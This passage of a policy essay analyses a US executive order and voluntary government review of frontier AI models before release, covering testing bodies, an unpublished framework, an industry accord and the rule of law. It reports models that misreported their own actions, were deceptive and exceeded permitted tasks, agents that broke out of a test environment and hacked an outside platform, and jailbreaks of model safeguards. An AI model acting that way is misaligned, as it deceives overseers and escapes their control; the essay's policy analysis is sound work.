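The label "covered" means that a model is good at hacking, not that it has failed the review. The same skill makes the model useful for finding software flaws before criminals do. The order therefore directs the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with industry to coordinate finding these flaws and distributing fixes. It also directs CISA to help organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate.

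The benchmark measures what a model can do, and the order does not ask the agencies to measure how well the model's safeguards prevent misuse. The June dispute was mostly about safeguards, so a benchmark score would not have settled it. On 30 June, Anthropic promised to let the government test both its future models and their safeguards, which covers some of what the order leaves out, but only for one company.

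### What happens if officials dislike the result

The order does not define an unacceptable result or require officials to give the developer their findings by the end of the 30 days. It gives them no power to extend the period and does not specify what a developer should do if they ask for more time. A developer that has heard nothing by day 30 can apparently go ahead, though after June few would want to do so without checking first.

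Under Trump's order, nothing in the section on the review "shall be construed to authorize" a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. This clause stops officials from citing the section as their authority for a licensing system, but they can still use any powers they have under other laws, which a separate clause preserves. Developers could not enforce the licensing clause in court, because the order ends with a standard provision that it creates no legal rights against the government.

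Officials worried by a test result therefore have the same options as before. They can advise the developer, ask it to wait, or look for an existing legal power such as export control. A law firm predicted in an analysis on Mondaq that taking part in the review might prove nearly mandatory, partly because a company that declined would risk national security scrutiny. Kessler's July warning about the tools at BIS's disposal makes that prediction look sound.

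The order also covers only hacking risks. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was mediocre at breaking into computers would not count as a covered frontier model.

### CAISI's testing agreements

CAISI was testing models before the order and did not need the order to do so. By May 2026 it had agreements with five developers: OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, which signed that month. By then it had completed more than 40 evaluations, often of versions with reduced safeguards. This shows what a user might get from a model after bypassing its safeguards, which is close to what officials wanted to know about Fable.

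The order does not mention CAISI. CAISI's parent body is only one of several that the agencies must consult, and the NSA director makes the final decision on the threshold. But CAISI did much of the practical work in June, when it ran additional tests on GPT-5.6. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported in August that the new framework would probably mirror evaluations already under way. Most likely, developers will continue to work with CAISI's testers while the NSA and the White House decide what the results mean.

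CAISI is small for this task. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). It has also had trouble keeping a leader. The government hired a director in April and fired him within days, and his successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST has since run the office on an acting basis.

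Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked CAISI's staff to report informally to a White House office. Critics worry that political staff could soften or suppress CAISI's findings. Others think being closer to the president might bring CAISI more attention and money. Because CAISI has largely stopped publishing its work, outsiders would struggle to tell whether its findings had changed.

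### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official announced that the framework was complete and had met its 1 August deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that the White House would not disclose its contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it. On 4 August officials went through it with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cited three sources who said that there was no plan to publish it and that uninvited companies did not know what was in it.

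What the public knows about the text comes mainly from people who were briefed on those meetings and then spoke to Axios. By their account:

- A covered model is closed, meaning that the developer keeps the weights private, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses national security risks. The framework does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk".
- Open models are excluded, and nothing in the framework restricts them once a developer has released them.
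- During the 30-day review, the government keeps the model in a high-security environment, limits which employees can use it and logs who does.
- Officials from several parts of the administration take part in the review, and no single office runs it.

At the meetings, officials also encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release rather than early versions. This makes the tests more realistic, because a developer can change a model considerably in the last stages of training. But it leaves less time to fix any problems the testers find.

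If the sources described the framework's definition accurately, it covers a narrower range of models than the one in Trump's order but lets officials look for a wider range of dangers. The order covers any model that passes a threshold for hacking ability, whether the developer keeps the weights private or publishes them. The framework refers to "national security risks", which could include far more than hacking.

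Excluding open models is odd from a safety standpoint. No one can withdraw published weights, so a review before release matters more for open models than for closed ones. But a voluntary American review was never likely to attract the Chinese companies that publish some of the most capable open models, so including open models would mostly have affected American developers.

Semafor's *White House's AI framework close hold fuels industry concerns* reported industry fears that, with the text kept private, companies that had not been briefed would not volunteer for a review they knew so little about. Axios' sources expected many companies with less advanced systems to be left out anyway. But without a clear public definition of "state-of-the-art", a company whose models are improving quickly cannot tell when it should ask to join.

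### The lawsuit over the text

Officials told companies in August that they would hold a public event about the framework later that month. By 10 September the text was still unpublished, according to CBS News. A coalition of groups had written to Trump the day before, asking him to release it (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026).

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone ask for federal records, and sued on 1 September. Its *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that officials now decide who may launch a model and who may use it. This is a plaintiff's description, and the White House denies that it approves releases. The two sides reached an agreement in September, according to The Information's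 *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*, but on 30 October the government declined to produce the key documents.

The government did have to list the records it was withholding. Bot Mutiny describes the list, which covers 30 records totaling 60 pages. One is the framework, a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. Another is the draft order of 24 May, which the government cites as its record of the legal authority for the framework. The other 28 are messages to AI companies, dated from 25 June to 17 September, that identify trusted partners "cleared for pre-release access to a covered model", in Bot Mutiny's words.

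The first message went out the day before OpenAI opened its preview of GPT-5.6, so officials were clearing partners more than five weeks before they finished the framework. The government said it took the partners' names from confidential customer lists that companies had submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director. This supports Altman's private description of the GPT-5.6 preview, in which the government approved access customer by customer, over OpenAI's milder public statement that it had shared the partners' names. During a preview, clearing customers differs little from clearing the release itself, though officials could still maintain that they did only the former.

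The government argues that releasing the framework could cause "grave damage to national security". It claims exemptions for classified information, confidential business information and advice within the government. The first exemption seems to conflict with *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026), which reported in August that the benchmark and its thresholds were classified but the framework was not. Officials may have classified the framework later, or it may contain details about the benchmark. Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on any of the government's claims.

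No one appears to have reported the framework's publication since then. Sean Cairncross, one of the officials who knew it best, lost his post as National Cyber Director in November, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*. He had put the June order into practice. His successor is Kirsten Davies, previously the Pentagon's chief information officer. If she runs the review differently, companies that have never seen the text will not be able to tell whether the rules have changed or she is applying the same rules differently.

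### Which models have gone through it

Nobody outside the process has a complete list. CBS News points out that neither the government nor the companies have to publish a review's results or even disclose that it took place.

OpenAI's Astra is the clearest case. In early September, Altman said OpenAI had submitted the model for review and called the process "productive". He did not say what the testers found or whether OpenAI changed anything. GPT-5.6 also went through government testing, but before the framework existed.

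Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 probably went through some form of review. Anthropic announced that only a group of US organisations could use the model, and that it was working with the government to extend access to more partners in the US and abroad. This looks like the trusted-partner stage in the order, although Anthropic did not mention the framework in the parts of its announcement quoted in the press.

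The case of Mythos 5.1 also shows how the review can affect other governments. In September the Office of the National Cyber Director asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to the UK's AI Security Institute until the US government had tested them. Politico broke the story, which the Greek news site Enikos relayed in *Ο Λευκός Οίκος ζήτησε από τις OpenAI και Anthropic να μην διαθέσουν*. A senior US official said that the administration wanted to make sure American systems were safe before companies shared them with allies, and that this was its policy for every new frontier model.

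The order gives some support to this policy because it puts the government ahead of "other trusted partners", which could include the British institute. But the order lets developers choose whether to offer early access, and a policy covering every new frontier model makes it much harder for them to decline. The White House office that requested the policy had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6.

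The institute's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release but did not have access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. OpenAI may have shared Astra before the request arrived, waited until the American tests were over, or ignored the request. The institute is one of the best-funded government testers in the world, but it could not examine Mythos 5.1 before Anthropic's American customers began using it. Its absence could make the American review less well informed, since it had made early progress towards a universal jailbreak for Fable 5 in a brief round of testing.

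### The September accord

On Tuesday 29 September Trump met the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceX and Nvidia, and they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The June order concerns the period before a model's release and people who might use the model for hacking. The accord covers how companies supervise their models over time, including whether a model follows its developer's intentions. Developers had recently disclosed several incidents in which AI systems acted unexpectedly, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

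The accord has four layers of control, all inside the companies or paid for by them. On 3 December the White House and the six companies agreed dates for each, which CNA reports from the White House's statement:

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for monitoring models in critical areas, so that they do not access computer systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 |
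| Internal controls | Have minimum standards for those controls in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance with the accord | 31 January 2027 |

These are the first firm dates in the accord, but they are not legally binding. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), quoting Semafor, calls the accord "nonbinding". The board committees' meeting is described only as an aim. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, also reports January dates for the standards and the board reviews.

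The auditors are due a month before the standards, so an auditor who starts work on 31 December may have no agreed minimum to check a company against until the end of January. The standards are internal, so six companies could adopt six different minimums. The announced dates include none for publishing the auditors' findings.

Even a capable auditor will have difficulty assessing a model. Alex Mallen, a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to learn from a test how a model will behave outside that test. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, said that evaluations are becoming less accurate as systems grow more complex, and that testing several AI systems working together is "a mess". NPR also reports that outside evaluators have much less power than the companies they assess and may have conflicts of interest. The companies will hire the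 auditors themselves, and the White House did not say in December what a company must do if its auditor concludes that a model is unsafe.

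## The arguments for and against voluntary review before release

The June order does not require a developer to hold back a model that government testers consider dangerous. Supporters of voluntary review are content with that because they want officials to inform developers without overruling them. Some critics want the government to stay out of releases altogether, and others want it to have the power to block them.

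### No government review

Opponents of any government review reason roughly as follows:

1. Delaying a useful technology harms the people who would have used it, and delaying it only in America helps China.
2. Politicians will eventually use a power over releases against companies they dislike.
3. Developers have their own reasons to hold back a dangerous model, and criminal law already covers people who misuse one.

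Some opponents of review conclude that developers alone should decide when to release a model. The Washington Examiner's *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control* (2026) claims that officials have held back promising medicines by insisting on approving them and would do the same to AI. *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026) names the investor Marc Andreessen and David Sacks among those who dismiss most of the feared dangers as hypothetical.

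That dismissal became harder to sustain after Mythos. Even Sacks has conceded that its hacking risks are "more on the real side", and in June he defended a measure far harsher than a review. Criminal law is also a weak substitute for caution before release, because prosecutors act after the damage and may not be able to reach an attacker abroad.

The claim that developers restrain themselves has better support. Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from the public in April 2026, although no law required it to. In August, OpenAI concluded from its own tests that it could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its upcoming model Astra. According to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements.

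OpenAI went further with the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the model (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, OpenAI made this decision because the model was more deceptive than its predecessor, in some tests misreported what it had done, and tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission to perform. Rai adds that earlier in September, Altman and Amodei had joined other industry leaders in calling for slower AI development and stronger safety measures.

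The GPT-6.1 Astra case supports the opponents of government review more than the other cases do. The June order directs the NSA to measure hacking ability, so a tester who followed it closely could have missed the deception and overreach that OpenAI found.

But OpenAI also chose the standard and decided whether the model met it. Its head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, acknowledged that safety involves a trade-off, and a company losing customers to a rival might make that trade-off differently. Apart from Anthropic's decision in April, all these delays came after the June shutdown, so it is hard to separate the companies' own caution from fear of another letter. Outsiders also hear about models that companies hold back much more often than about those they should have held back.

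### How well companies keep voluntary promises

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) checked companies' safety promises more systematically in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* They examined 16 companies that had made eight commitments to the Biden White House, most of them in 2023. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a company used outside testers, and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest with 83%, and Apple, which had signed a year after most of the others, scored lowest with 13%.

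A low score in this study does not prove that a company broke its commitments. The companies had not promised to publish evidence on most of these points, and they have good reason to keep some security measures secret. Eleven of the 16 scored zero on protecting model weights, which could reflect poor security or a sensible decision not to disclose their measures. Other scores are probably too high, because companies that made no AI-generated audio or images received full marks for labelling them.

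It is easier to check whether a company has published a document. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 20 companies promised to publish frameworks setting out which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do about them. They also promised not to release a model if they could not keep its risks below that level. Eight had still not published a framework about 18 months later, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

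Companies promise rather little in their existing safety frameworks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored twelve of them on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that copied its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so all twelve had room to improve even if aviation is too demanding a benchmark for such a young industry. Many of the frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps like pausing development, which makes those commitments hard to break.

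Companies can also rewrite their promises. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions of these frameworks and compared each change with the company's own account of it. Three quarters of the changes weakened or removed a commitment. In 64% of cases, the company's account did not reveal what had happened to the commitment, and in 30% it did not mention even the general type of commitment affected. Companies left 70% of weakenings unexplained, compared with 52% of strengthenings.

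Zhu used an AI system for the first round of coding and reviewed about a third of the results. No second person coded them independently. The exact percentages therefore deserve some caution, although most of Zhu's corrections went against the main finding. Companies' practices also varied. Anthropic has published marked-up copies of its recent revisions, while xAI published no account of its changes.

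None of these studies measures what companies do when a test goes badly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outsiders had done little to assess whether companies follow their own frameworks, partly because no standard external audit exists. The studies suggest that companies differ widely and that the public often cannot check what they do. This weakens the case for relying on developers alone, and is also a problem for a voluntary review whose results nobody has to publish.

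### Voluntary review

The argument for voluntary review has these premises:

1. Government testers can find dangers that a developer has missed, and officials can warn the people who run vulnerable systems.
2. Officials do not yet know enough to decide reliably which models to forbid.
3. Developers will cooperate if the government does not threaten them.

Supporters of voluntary review argue that developers should give the government early access to models and keep the final decision on release. Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier proposed a version of this in May 2026, in which developers would share models with new capabilities with CAISI a few weeks before release. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, supported the proposal. Leicht and Phillips-Robins, of the Carnegie Endowment, also want to start with voluntary reviews at CAISI, but expect legislation to follow.

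#### Starting without Congress

The James Madison Institute points out that voluntary review needs no new law or legal authority, as Anthropic and OpenAI have shown by offering models for testing since 2024. Leicht and Phillips-Robins thought in July that Congress was unlikely to pass a major AI bill in 2026. They added that neither the government nor outside testing organisations were ready to examine models on a large scale, so a mandatory scheme would have faced the same shortage of testers.

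The shortage is also a problem for voluntary review. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) argues that the administration has undermined trust in its ability to oversee AI by gutting agencies and leaving itself open to outside interests. A president can set up a review quickly without Congress, but a large one would need congressional funding.

#### Whether companies share more when nobody forces them

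The best argument for this claim is a scenario from Leicht and Phillips-Robins in which a developer discovers dangerous biological abilities in its next model. If its executives have just seen the government shut down a competitor, they may hesitate to tell officials, and the country would lose time to prepare.

Companies' actual disclosures do not clearly support the claim. Of the 16 companies that Wang and colleagues examined, only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they had given the government non-public information about risks, through their testing agreements. No regulation prevented the other 14 from doing the same. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements on 5 May 2026, the same week newspapers reported that Trump was considering a veto over new models. Anthropic made its longest list of promises about access and information while negotiating an end to the export controls.

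Fear may therefore make companies more likely to agree to a review but less candid during it. Officials can count the agreements but not the problems that companies decide not to mention.

#### Keeping up with the models

BBB National Programs' *Voluntary Review Is Not the Same Thing as AI Accountability* makes the familiar point that technology changes faster than legislation. When Britain's AI Security Institute compared two models released six months apart, its experts needed 40 times as long to find a jailbreak for biological misuse in the newer one. A law that required a fixed number of testing hours would soon have been out of date.

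But Congress could make review mandatory without writing the technical details into the statute, by requiring developers to submit models and letting an agency update the tests. People can also use flexibility to lower standards, as companies did in most of the changes that Zhu traced.

#### What happens when a company declines

Critics who want a mandatory review object that companies can refuse to take part in a voluntary one. This happened in Britain with Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic released to approved partners on 1 September. The *Financial Times* reported that Anthropic declined to submit the model to the AI Security Institute before release, although it gave similar American organisations access, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) adds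 that the decision caused concern inside the British government. Anthropic may have refused because the US government asked for new models to be kept from British testers, but either way the institute had no right to demand access.

A developer that takes part can also ignore the findings. An article in Just Security praises the order's focus on hacking but says its main flaw is that it doesn't make the review mandatory.

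The other worry is that voluntary review puts participating developers at a competitive disadvantage. If one developer gives officials 30 days with a finished model and its rival skips the review, the rival can reach customers a month earlier. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) describes a general pattern in which one company weakens its safety standards and market pressure pushes the others to follow. A developer can reduce the loss by preparing its launch during the review, but it cannot sell the model during that time.

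In the United States, these objections have been less serious in practice than in theory. OpenAI submitted Astra, and after June few leading developers would want officials to discover that they had skipped the review, because officials might punish a refusal. Another group of critics objects to that possibility of punishment.

### When voluntary review becomes control

Adam Thierer, who studies technology policy at the free-market R Street Institute, argues that "voluntary" arrangements give officials control without the limits a law would impose. After the Fable shutdown, he called the government's vetting plan "not voluntary at all" in the institute's *Trump promised to bring order to AI oversight. That lasted 2 weeks*. He worried that politically unpopular companies would have to withdraw models to satisfy people in the administration.

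Thierer's concern does not depend on which party is in power. In 2023 he warned that Joe Biden might turn voluntary guidelines into a "back-door regulatory regime for AI", as quoted in R Street Institute's *Biden touts safety in AI order that gives feds more control*.

The law firm Ropes & Gray expects that if most developers join a voluntary scheme, others may judge whether a company has been careful by whether it joined. Kristian Stout supports keeping the review voluntary, but warns in ICLE's *White House AI Order Gets Security Right, but Review Process Needs Guardrails* (2026) that it could turn into gatekeeping that favours established companies. These companies have staff with security clearances and contacts in Washington, while a start-up may not know whom to call. Just Security raises the possibility that a developer and the government might indefinitely restrict a model to themselves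 and a few trusted partners.

Londoño (2026), in *The White House's Approach to Frontier AI*, concludes that voluntary review can be worse than formal licensing, because a licensing agency at least has to decide on technical grounds, give reasons and allow an appeal. Londoño writes for the libertarian Cato Institute and dislikes licensing too. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argues that nobody knows what a developer must do to get approval, and that this apparently includes the administration.

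The Fable case supports this argument less than it first appears to. Londoño takes it as evidence that companies that refuse the tests will probably face retaliation, but Anthropic had let the government test Fable's safeguards, and officials shut the model down anyway. Londoño also writes that Anthropic claimed to have received assurances that the model was safe, whereas the company's statement of 12 June mentions only joint testing. Commerce used export powers that it would still have if the review were abolished, and officials would then have less technical information when they used them.

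The GPT-5.6 preview fits Thierer's description much better, because OpenAI seems to have waited for approval that, according to the White House, it did not need. Yet voluntary testing had gone on since 2024 without leading to government control, which came only when a model had alarming abilities and officials were willing to use other powers.

A review could stay voluntary in practice if officials could not punish a company for declining it. The administration would have to promise not to use export controls or contracts as punishment, and companies would need a reason to believe the promise. Without that assurance, participation depends either on companies' goodwill or partly on their fear of being punished.

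### What testers can learn in 30 days

Nobody appears to have published a direct measurement of how much testers find in 30 days. As a rough estimate, a ten-person government team working eight hours a day would spend 1,760 hours on a model in that time, assuming 22 working days. Anthropic, two governments and several private organisations spent thousands of hours testing Fable's safeguards before its launch, so the government team would probably do less testing than they had already done.

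Those testers found no universal jailbreak, but within about two days of the launch Amazon's researchers had found a narrow way around the safeguards. The two results are compatible, but they show that failing to find a jailbreak doesn't prove that none exists. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, then *n* independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*, which is about 5% when *p* is 3/*n*. After 3,000 failed attempts, testers could therefore rule out only success rates above about one in 1,000 at the usual 95% confidence level.

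A model with hundreds of millions of users faces far more than 3,000 attempts. Attackers also learn from failures and share what works, so the danger may be greater than calculated.

Measuring a model's hacking ability is easier. If a tester gets a model with its safeguards removed to break into a well-defended system, the model clearly has that ability. Thirty days may be enough to find out, though a tester who fails might have used the model badly. The order's benchmark is meant to measure hacking ability, but the officials who shut down Fable were worried about the harder question.

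The value of Fable's testing depends on who was right in June. If Sacks was right, the testers had missed a serious gap. If Anthropic was right, the testers had judged the safeguards correctly, but that did not prevent a recall. Either way, testing gave Anthropic no assurance that the government would leave the model alone.

### Mandatory review and the comparison with drugs

Supporters of a mandatory review with power to refuse argue from these premises:

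1. A dangerous model can harm people who never chose to use it.
2. The developer gains most from an early release but bears only part of the harm.
3. Officials can test at least some dangerous abilities well enough to set a threshold.

They conclude from this that the government should test the most capable models and be able to block a release. Anthropic agrees, despite its objections to the June order. It wrote on 12 June that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear" and based on technical facts. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares frontier models with aeroplanes, which have to pass technical tests. Established developers can afford such tests more easily than newcomers, so Anthropic's support does not show that the rules would be fair to its competitors.

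The public seems to support review before release. Urwin (2026), in *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*, cites a Morning Consult poll in which more than 70% of respondents favoured legally required testing by an independent party. Support might fall if a review delayed a product that people wanted.

Kevin Hassett, director of the White House National Economic Council, made the boldest proposal on 6 May, when he said the White House was studying a process in which developers would release models only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not let companies sell a new drug until they have shown in trials that it is safe and effective. Tech Policy Press found that the draft Trump declined to sign two weeks later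 was nothing like this, because it let developers choose whether to take part.

#### What a drug trial measures

In a typical late-stage drug trial, researchers give the drug to some patients and a placebo or an existing treatment to others, then compare the two groups. This lets a regulator estimate how much good and harm the drug does, at a particular dose, to people similar to those who will take it.

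A model test usually has no comparison group. Testers learn that a model can find a software flaw, but not how many attackers would have found it without the model. Anthropic made a crude comparison when it gave the tasks in Amazon's report to weaker models. Testers could make a better one by giving a model to some inexperienced people and only ordinary tools to others, then comparing how far each group got with a difficult task. Officials would learn more from such a trial than from a benchmark score, but running one for every dangerous skill could easily take longer than 30 days.

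A hacking benchmark also doesn't measure a model's benefits. Insurance Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that the payments company Stripe used Anthropic's new software to finish in a day an engineering job that would have taken a team two months. A reviewer who sees only how well a model can hack can't weigh such benefits against the danger, as an FDA reviewer can when accepting serious side effects in a drug that saves lives.

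Users can also try to defeat a model's protections. Opioids are the closest comparison, since people misuse them in ways trials on supervised patients will not reveal. But a pill's chemistry stays the same after approval, whereas Anthropic changed Fable's safeguards within three weeks of its launch. A regulator would have to decide which changes need new approval.

If proving a model safe in Hassett's sense means proving that no jailbreak exists, nobody can currently do it. By December 2025 the AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested, so a regulator that refused every model with a known universal jailbreak would have refused all of them. Anthropic argued similarly about the June order, saying that recalls over narrow jailbreaks would halt nearly all new releases if officials applied the standard to everyone.

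This is a strong objection to Hassett's wording, but not to every mandatory review. Officials could require a developer to show that breaking its safeguards takes a certain amount of expert effort, and raise the requirement for more dangerous models. They could also restrict models above a set level of hacking ability to vetted users. The Just Security article argues that hacking ability suits a legal threshold because testers can measure it, with less dispute than there is over whether a model could help build a biological weapon. Officials would still have to judge how much risk to accept when setting the threshold.

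#### What delay costs defenders

Sick people may suffer while they wait for a drug, but releasing the drug does not help the disease. Both defenders and attackers want a hacking model, so the effect of delaying its release depends on which of them has to wait.

Suppose an American developer finishes a model today and attackers will get an equally capable one from a foreign company in 100 days. If trusted defenders can use the American model immediately, they have 100 days to find and repair flaws. A review that keeps the model from everyone for 60 days leaves the defenders 40 days and doesn't delay those attackers at all.

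Giving defenders early access avoids much of this problem. Leicht and Phillips-Robins cite Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks, which used a private version of Mythos to fix flaws, and think a few weeks' head start may have been enough. The FDA comparison therefore works better if the regulator controls only the public release than if nobody may use a model before the regulator approves it. Small organisations outside the partner programme would still have to wait.

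A head start of a few weeks would help much less against biological weapons, because governments need far longer to develop vaccines, watch for new pathogens and stockpile protective equipment than a software company needs to fix a flaw. If a model could help someone make such a weapon, a power to refuse release would be more valuable, since advance warning alone might not leave enough time to prepare. Leicht and Phillips-Robins want governments to begin these preparations before such a model exists, so that approval does not have to wait for them.

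They also point out that a review before release misses dangers inside the company. Before Astra was ready, OpenAI's agents had broken out of their testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI then paused much of its model development for two weeks, according to the reporter Deepa Seetharaman. A regulator could not have prevented the attack by blocking a release, because the agents were still being tested.

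## Public rules, stated reasons and the right to challenge an order

Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to stop a dangerous model, but it objected to how Commerce did so in June. Many critics with no stake in the company agreed, usually citing the rule of law, the principle that officials, like everyone else, should act under known rules. The Cato Institute, for example, complained that the administration had not announced the order, that developers could not have prepared for it and that its legal basis was doubtful. Two philosophers have described in more detail what the principle requires.

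### What Fuller and Raz ask of law

Lon Fuller, an American legal philosopher, gave the best-known list in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagined a king called Rex who tries to reform his country's law and fails in eight different ways, for instance by writing a code and keeping it secret. Each failure corresponds to a requirement:

1. General: officials decide by rules, not case by case.
2. Public: people can find out which rules apply to them.
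3. Forward-looking: officials don't punish people under rules made after the event.
4. Clear: people can understand what they have to do.
5. Consistent: nobody has to break one rule to obey another.
6. Possible to obey: the rules do not demand more than people can do.
7. Stable: the rules do not change so often that people cannot plan.
8. Applied as written: officials do what the rules say they will do.

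Fuller did not expect any government to meet all eight perfectly, but he thought that a country whose government failed completely on even one had no law at all. He saw the relationship between government and citizens as reciprocal. When a government announces rules, it assures people that it will judge them by those rules, and if it does not, they lose much of their reason to obey.

In "The Rule of Law and Its Virtue" (1977), Joseph Raz derived a similar list from the premise that law must be able to guide conduct. People cannot follow a rule they have never seen or one that changes every week. Raz added independent courts, fair hearings and judicial review of officials' decisions, because a published rule is a poor guide if officials can ignore it. But he compared the rule of law to the sharpness of a knife, which is useful for both good and bad purposes. On his view, passing or failing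 these tests would not by itself show whether the June order was the right decision.

Raz recognised that officials constantly give particular orders, as a police officer does when directing traffic, and that these cannot be general or permanent like laws. He asked instead that public, stable and general rules control who may give such orders and on what grounds. Lutnick's letter therefore has to be read together with the regulation he cited.

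### The letter of 12 June

Lutnick's letter named one company and two models, but the regulation behind it is general and published by the Bureau of Industry and Security. The regulation allows officials to impose a licence requirement on one company "individually by specific notice", so a lawyer at Anthropic could have known that such letters existed. But the only test is whether there is an "unacceptable risk" of military-intelligence use, and the regulation does not explain how officials measure that risk. At the July hearing, according to S&P Global, Representative Gregory Meeks complained that private letters to single companies were replacing transparent rules that apply equally to everyone.

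The letter bound only Anthropic, which received it and knew what it required. Everyone else had to rely on the company's announcement until Bloomberg published the text on 16 June. "Is informed" letters are not normally made public, but this matters more when millions of people lose a service than when a letter concerns one shipment of chips.

Lutnick's order restricted only future access to Fable, and he did not threaten to punish Anthropic for the three days in which foreigners had already used it. The Cato Institute's complaint is really about surprise rather than retroactive punishment. Anthropic may have been less surprised than its competitors if the White House had already threatened it with export controls over Mythos.

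The letter was only partly clear. Lutnick stated who could no longer have the models and explained how to apply for a licence, but he did not say what Anthropic had to change for the restriction to end. Rozenshtein called the letter "standardless".

Ten days before the letter, Trump had signed an executive order that ruled out mandatory preclearance of new models. The letter did not strictly contradict the order, although the R Street Institute thinks it did, because Trump had preserved agencies' existing powers. The letter is harder to reconcile with BIS's own advice to cloud companies, which for 17 years had given them no export-control reason to ask about their customers' nationality.

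Anthropic obeyed the order within about five hours, but to do so it had to cut off Americans, whom the order did not cover.

Lutnick imposed the restrictions "until further notice", loosened them after 14 days and withdrew them four days later. An emergency order should be easy to withdraw, so the fact that it was brief is not a fault in itself. Customers had more reason to worry that he had reserved the right to adjust the restrictions again.

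The letter does worst on the last requirement, that officials apply rules as written. Gizmodo points out that Lutnick cited the risk of diversion to military intelligence and did not mention cybersecurity, while the officials on the phone had been talking about the bypass. A developer that studied the regulation would have checked its customers for foreign spies rather than looking for gaps in its filters. Commerce could answer that the bypass would make the model useful to a foreign army, and Lutnick did refer to an evaluation of "diversion risks" when he loosened the controls, according to Axios. But he had not connected the bypass to diversion on 12 June. It is also doubtful whether the regulation could support a worldwide ban at all.

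In a later edition of his book, Fuller distinguished law from managerial direction. A manager's instructions must be known to the employee, reasonably clear and possible to carry out, but they need not be general, and the manager is free to depart from them. The letter resembles such an instruction more than a law.

### The unpublished review framework

The framework that officials finished in August is a general text, so Fuller's list fits it more naturally. Because the government has withheld the text, the assessments below rely on what people who were briefed on it told Axios.

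| Requirement | What outsiders know | Result |
|---|---|---|
| General | It covers a class of closed, state-of-the-art models | Passes |
| Public | Officials showed it only to companies they had invited | Fails |
| Forward-looking | It concerns models that developers have not yet released | Passes |
| Clear | It does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk" | Fails |
| Consistent | Developers may decline the review, but Kessler warned that BIS has tools to use against those that leave the order's path | Doubtful |
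| Possible to obey | An invited developer can lend the government a nearly finished model for 30 days | Passes |
| Stable | Officials could change the text without outsiders noticing | Unknown |
| Applied as written | Outsiders cannot compare officials' decisions with the text | Unknown |

The two unknowns follow from the secrecy. A developer that officials have briefed may find the framework a good guide, so on Raz's account it works as law only for some companies.

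The government might reply that it has no duty to publish a voluntary scheme because the scheme is not law. That would be convincing if developers could refuse without consequences, but since June they have had reason to doubt that they can.

### Due process and the Mathews test

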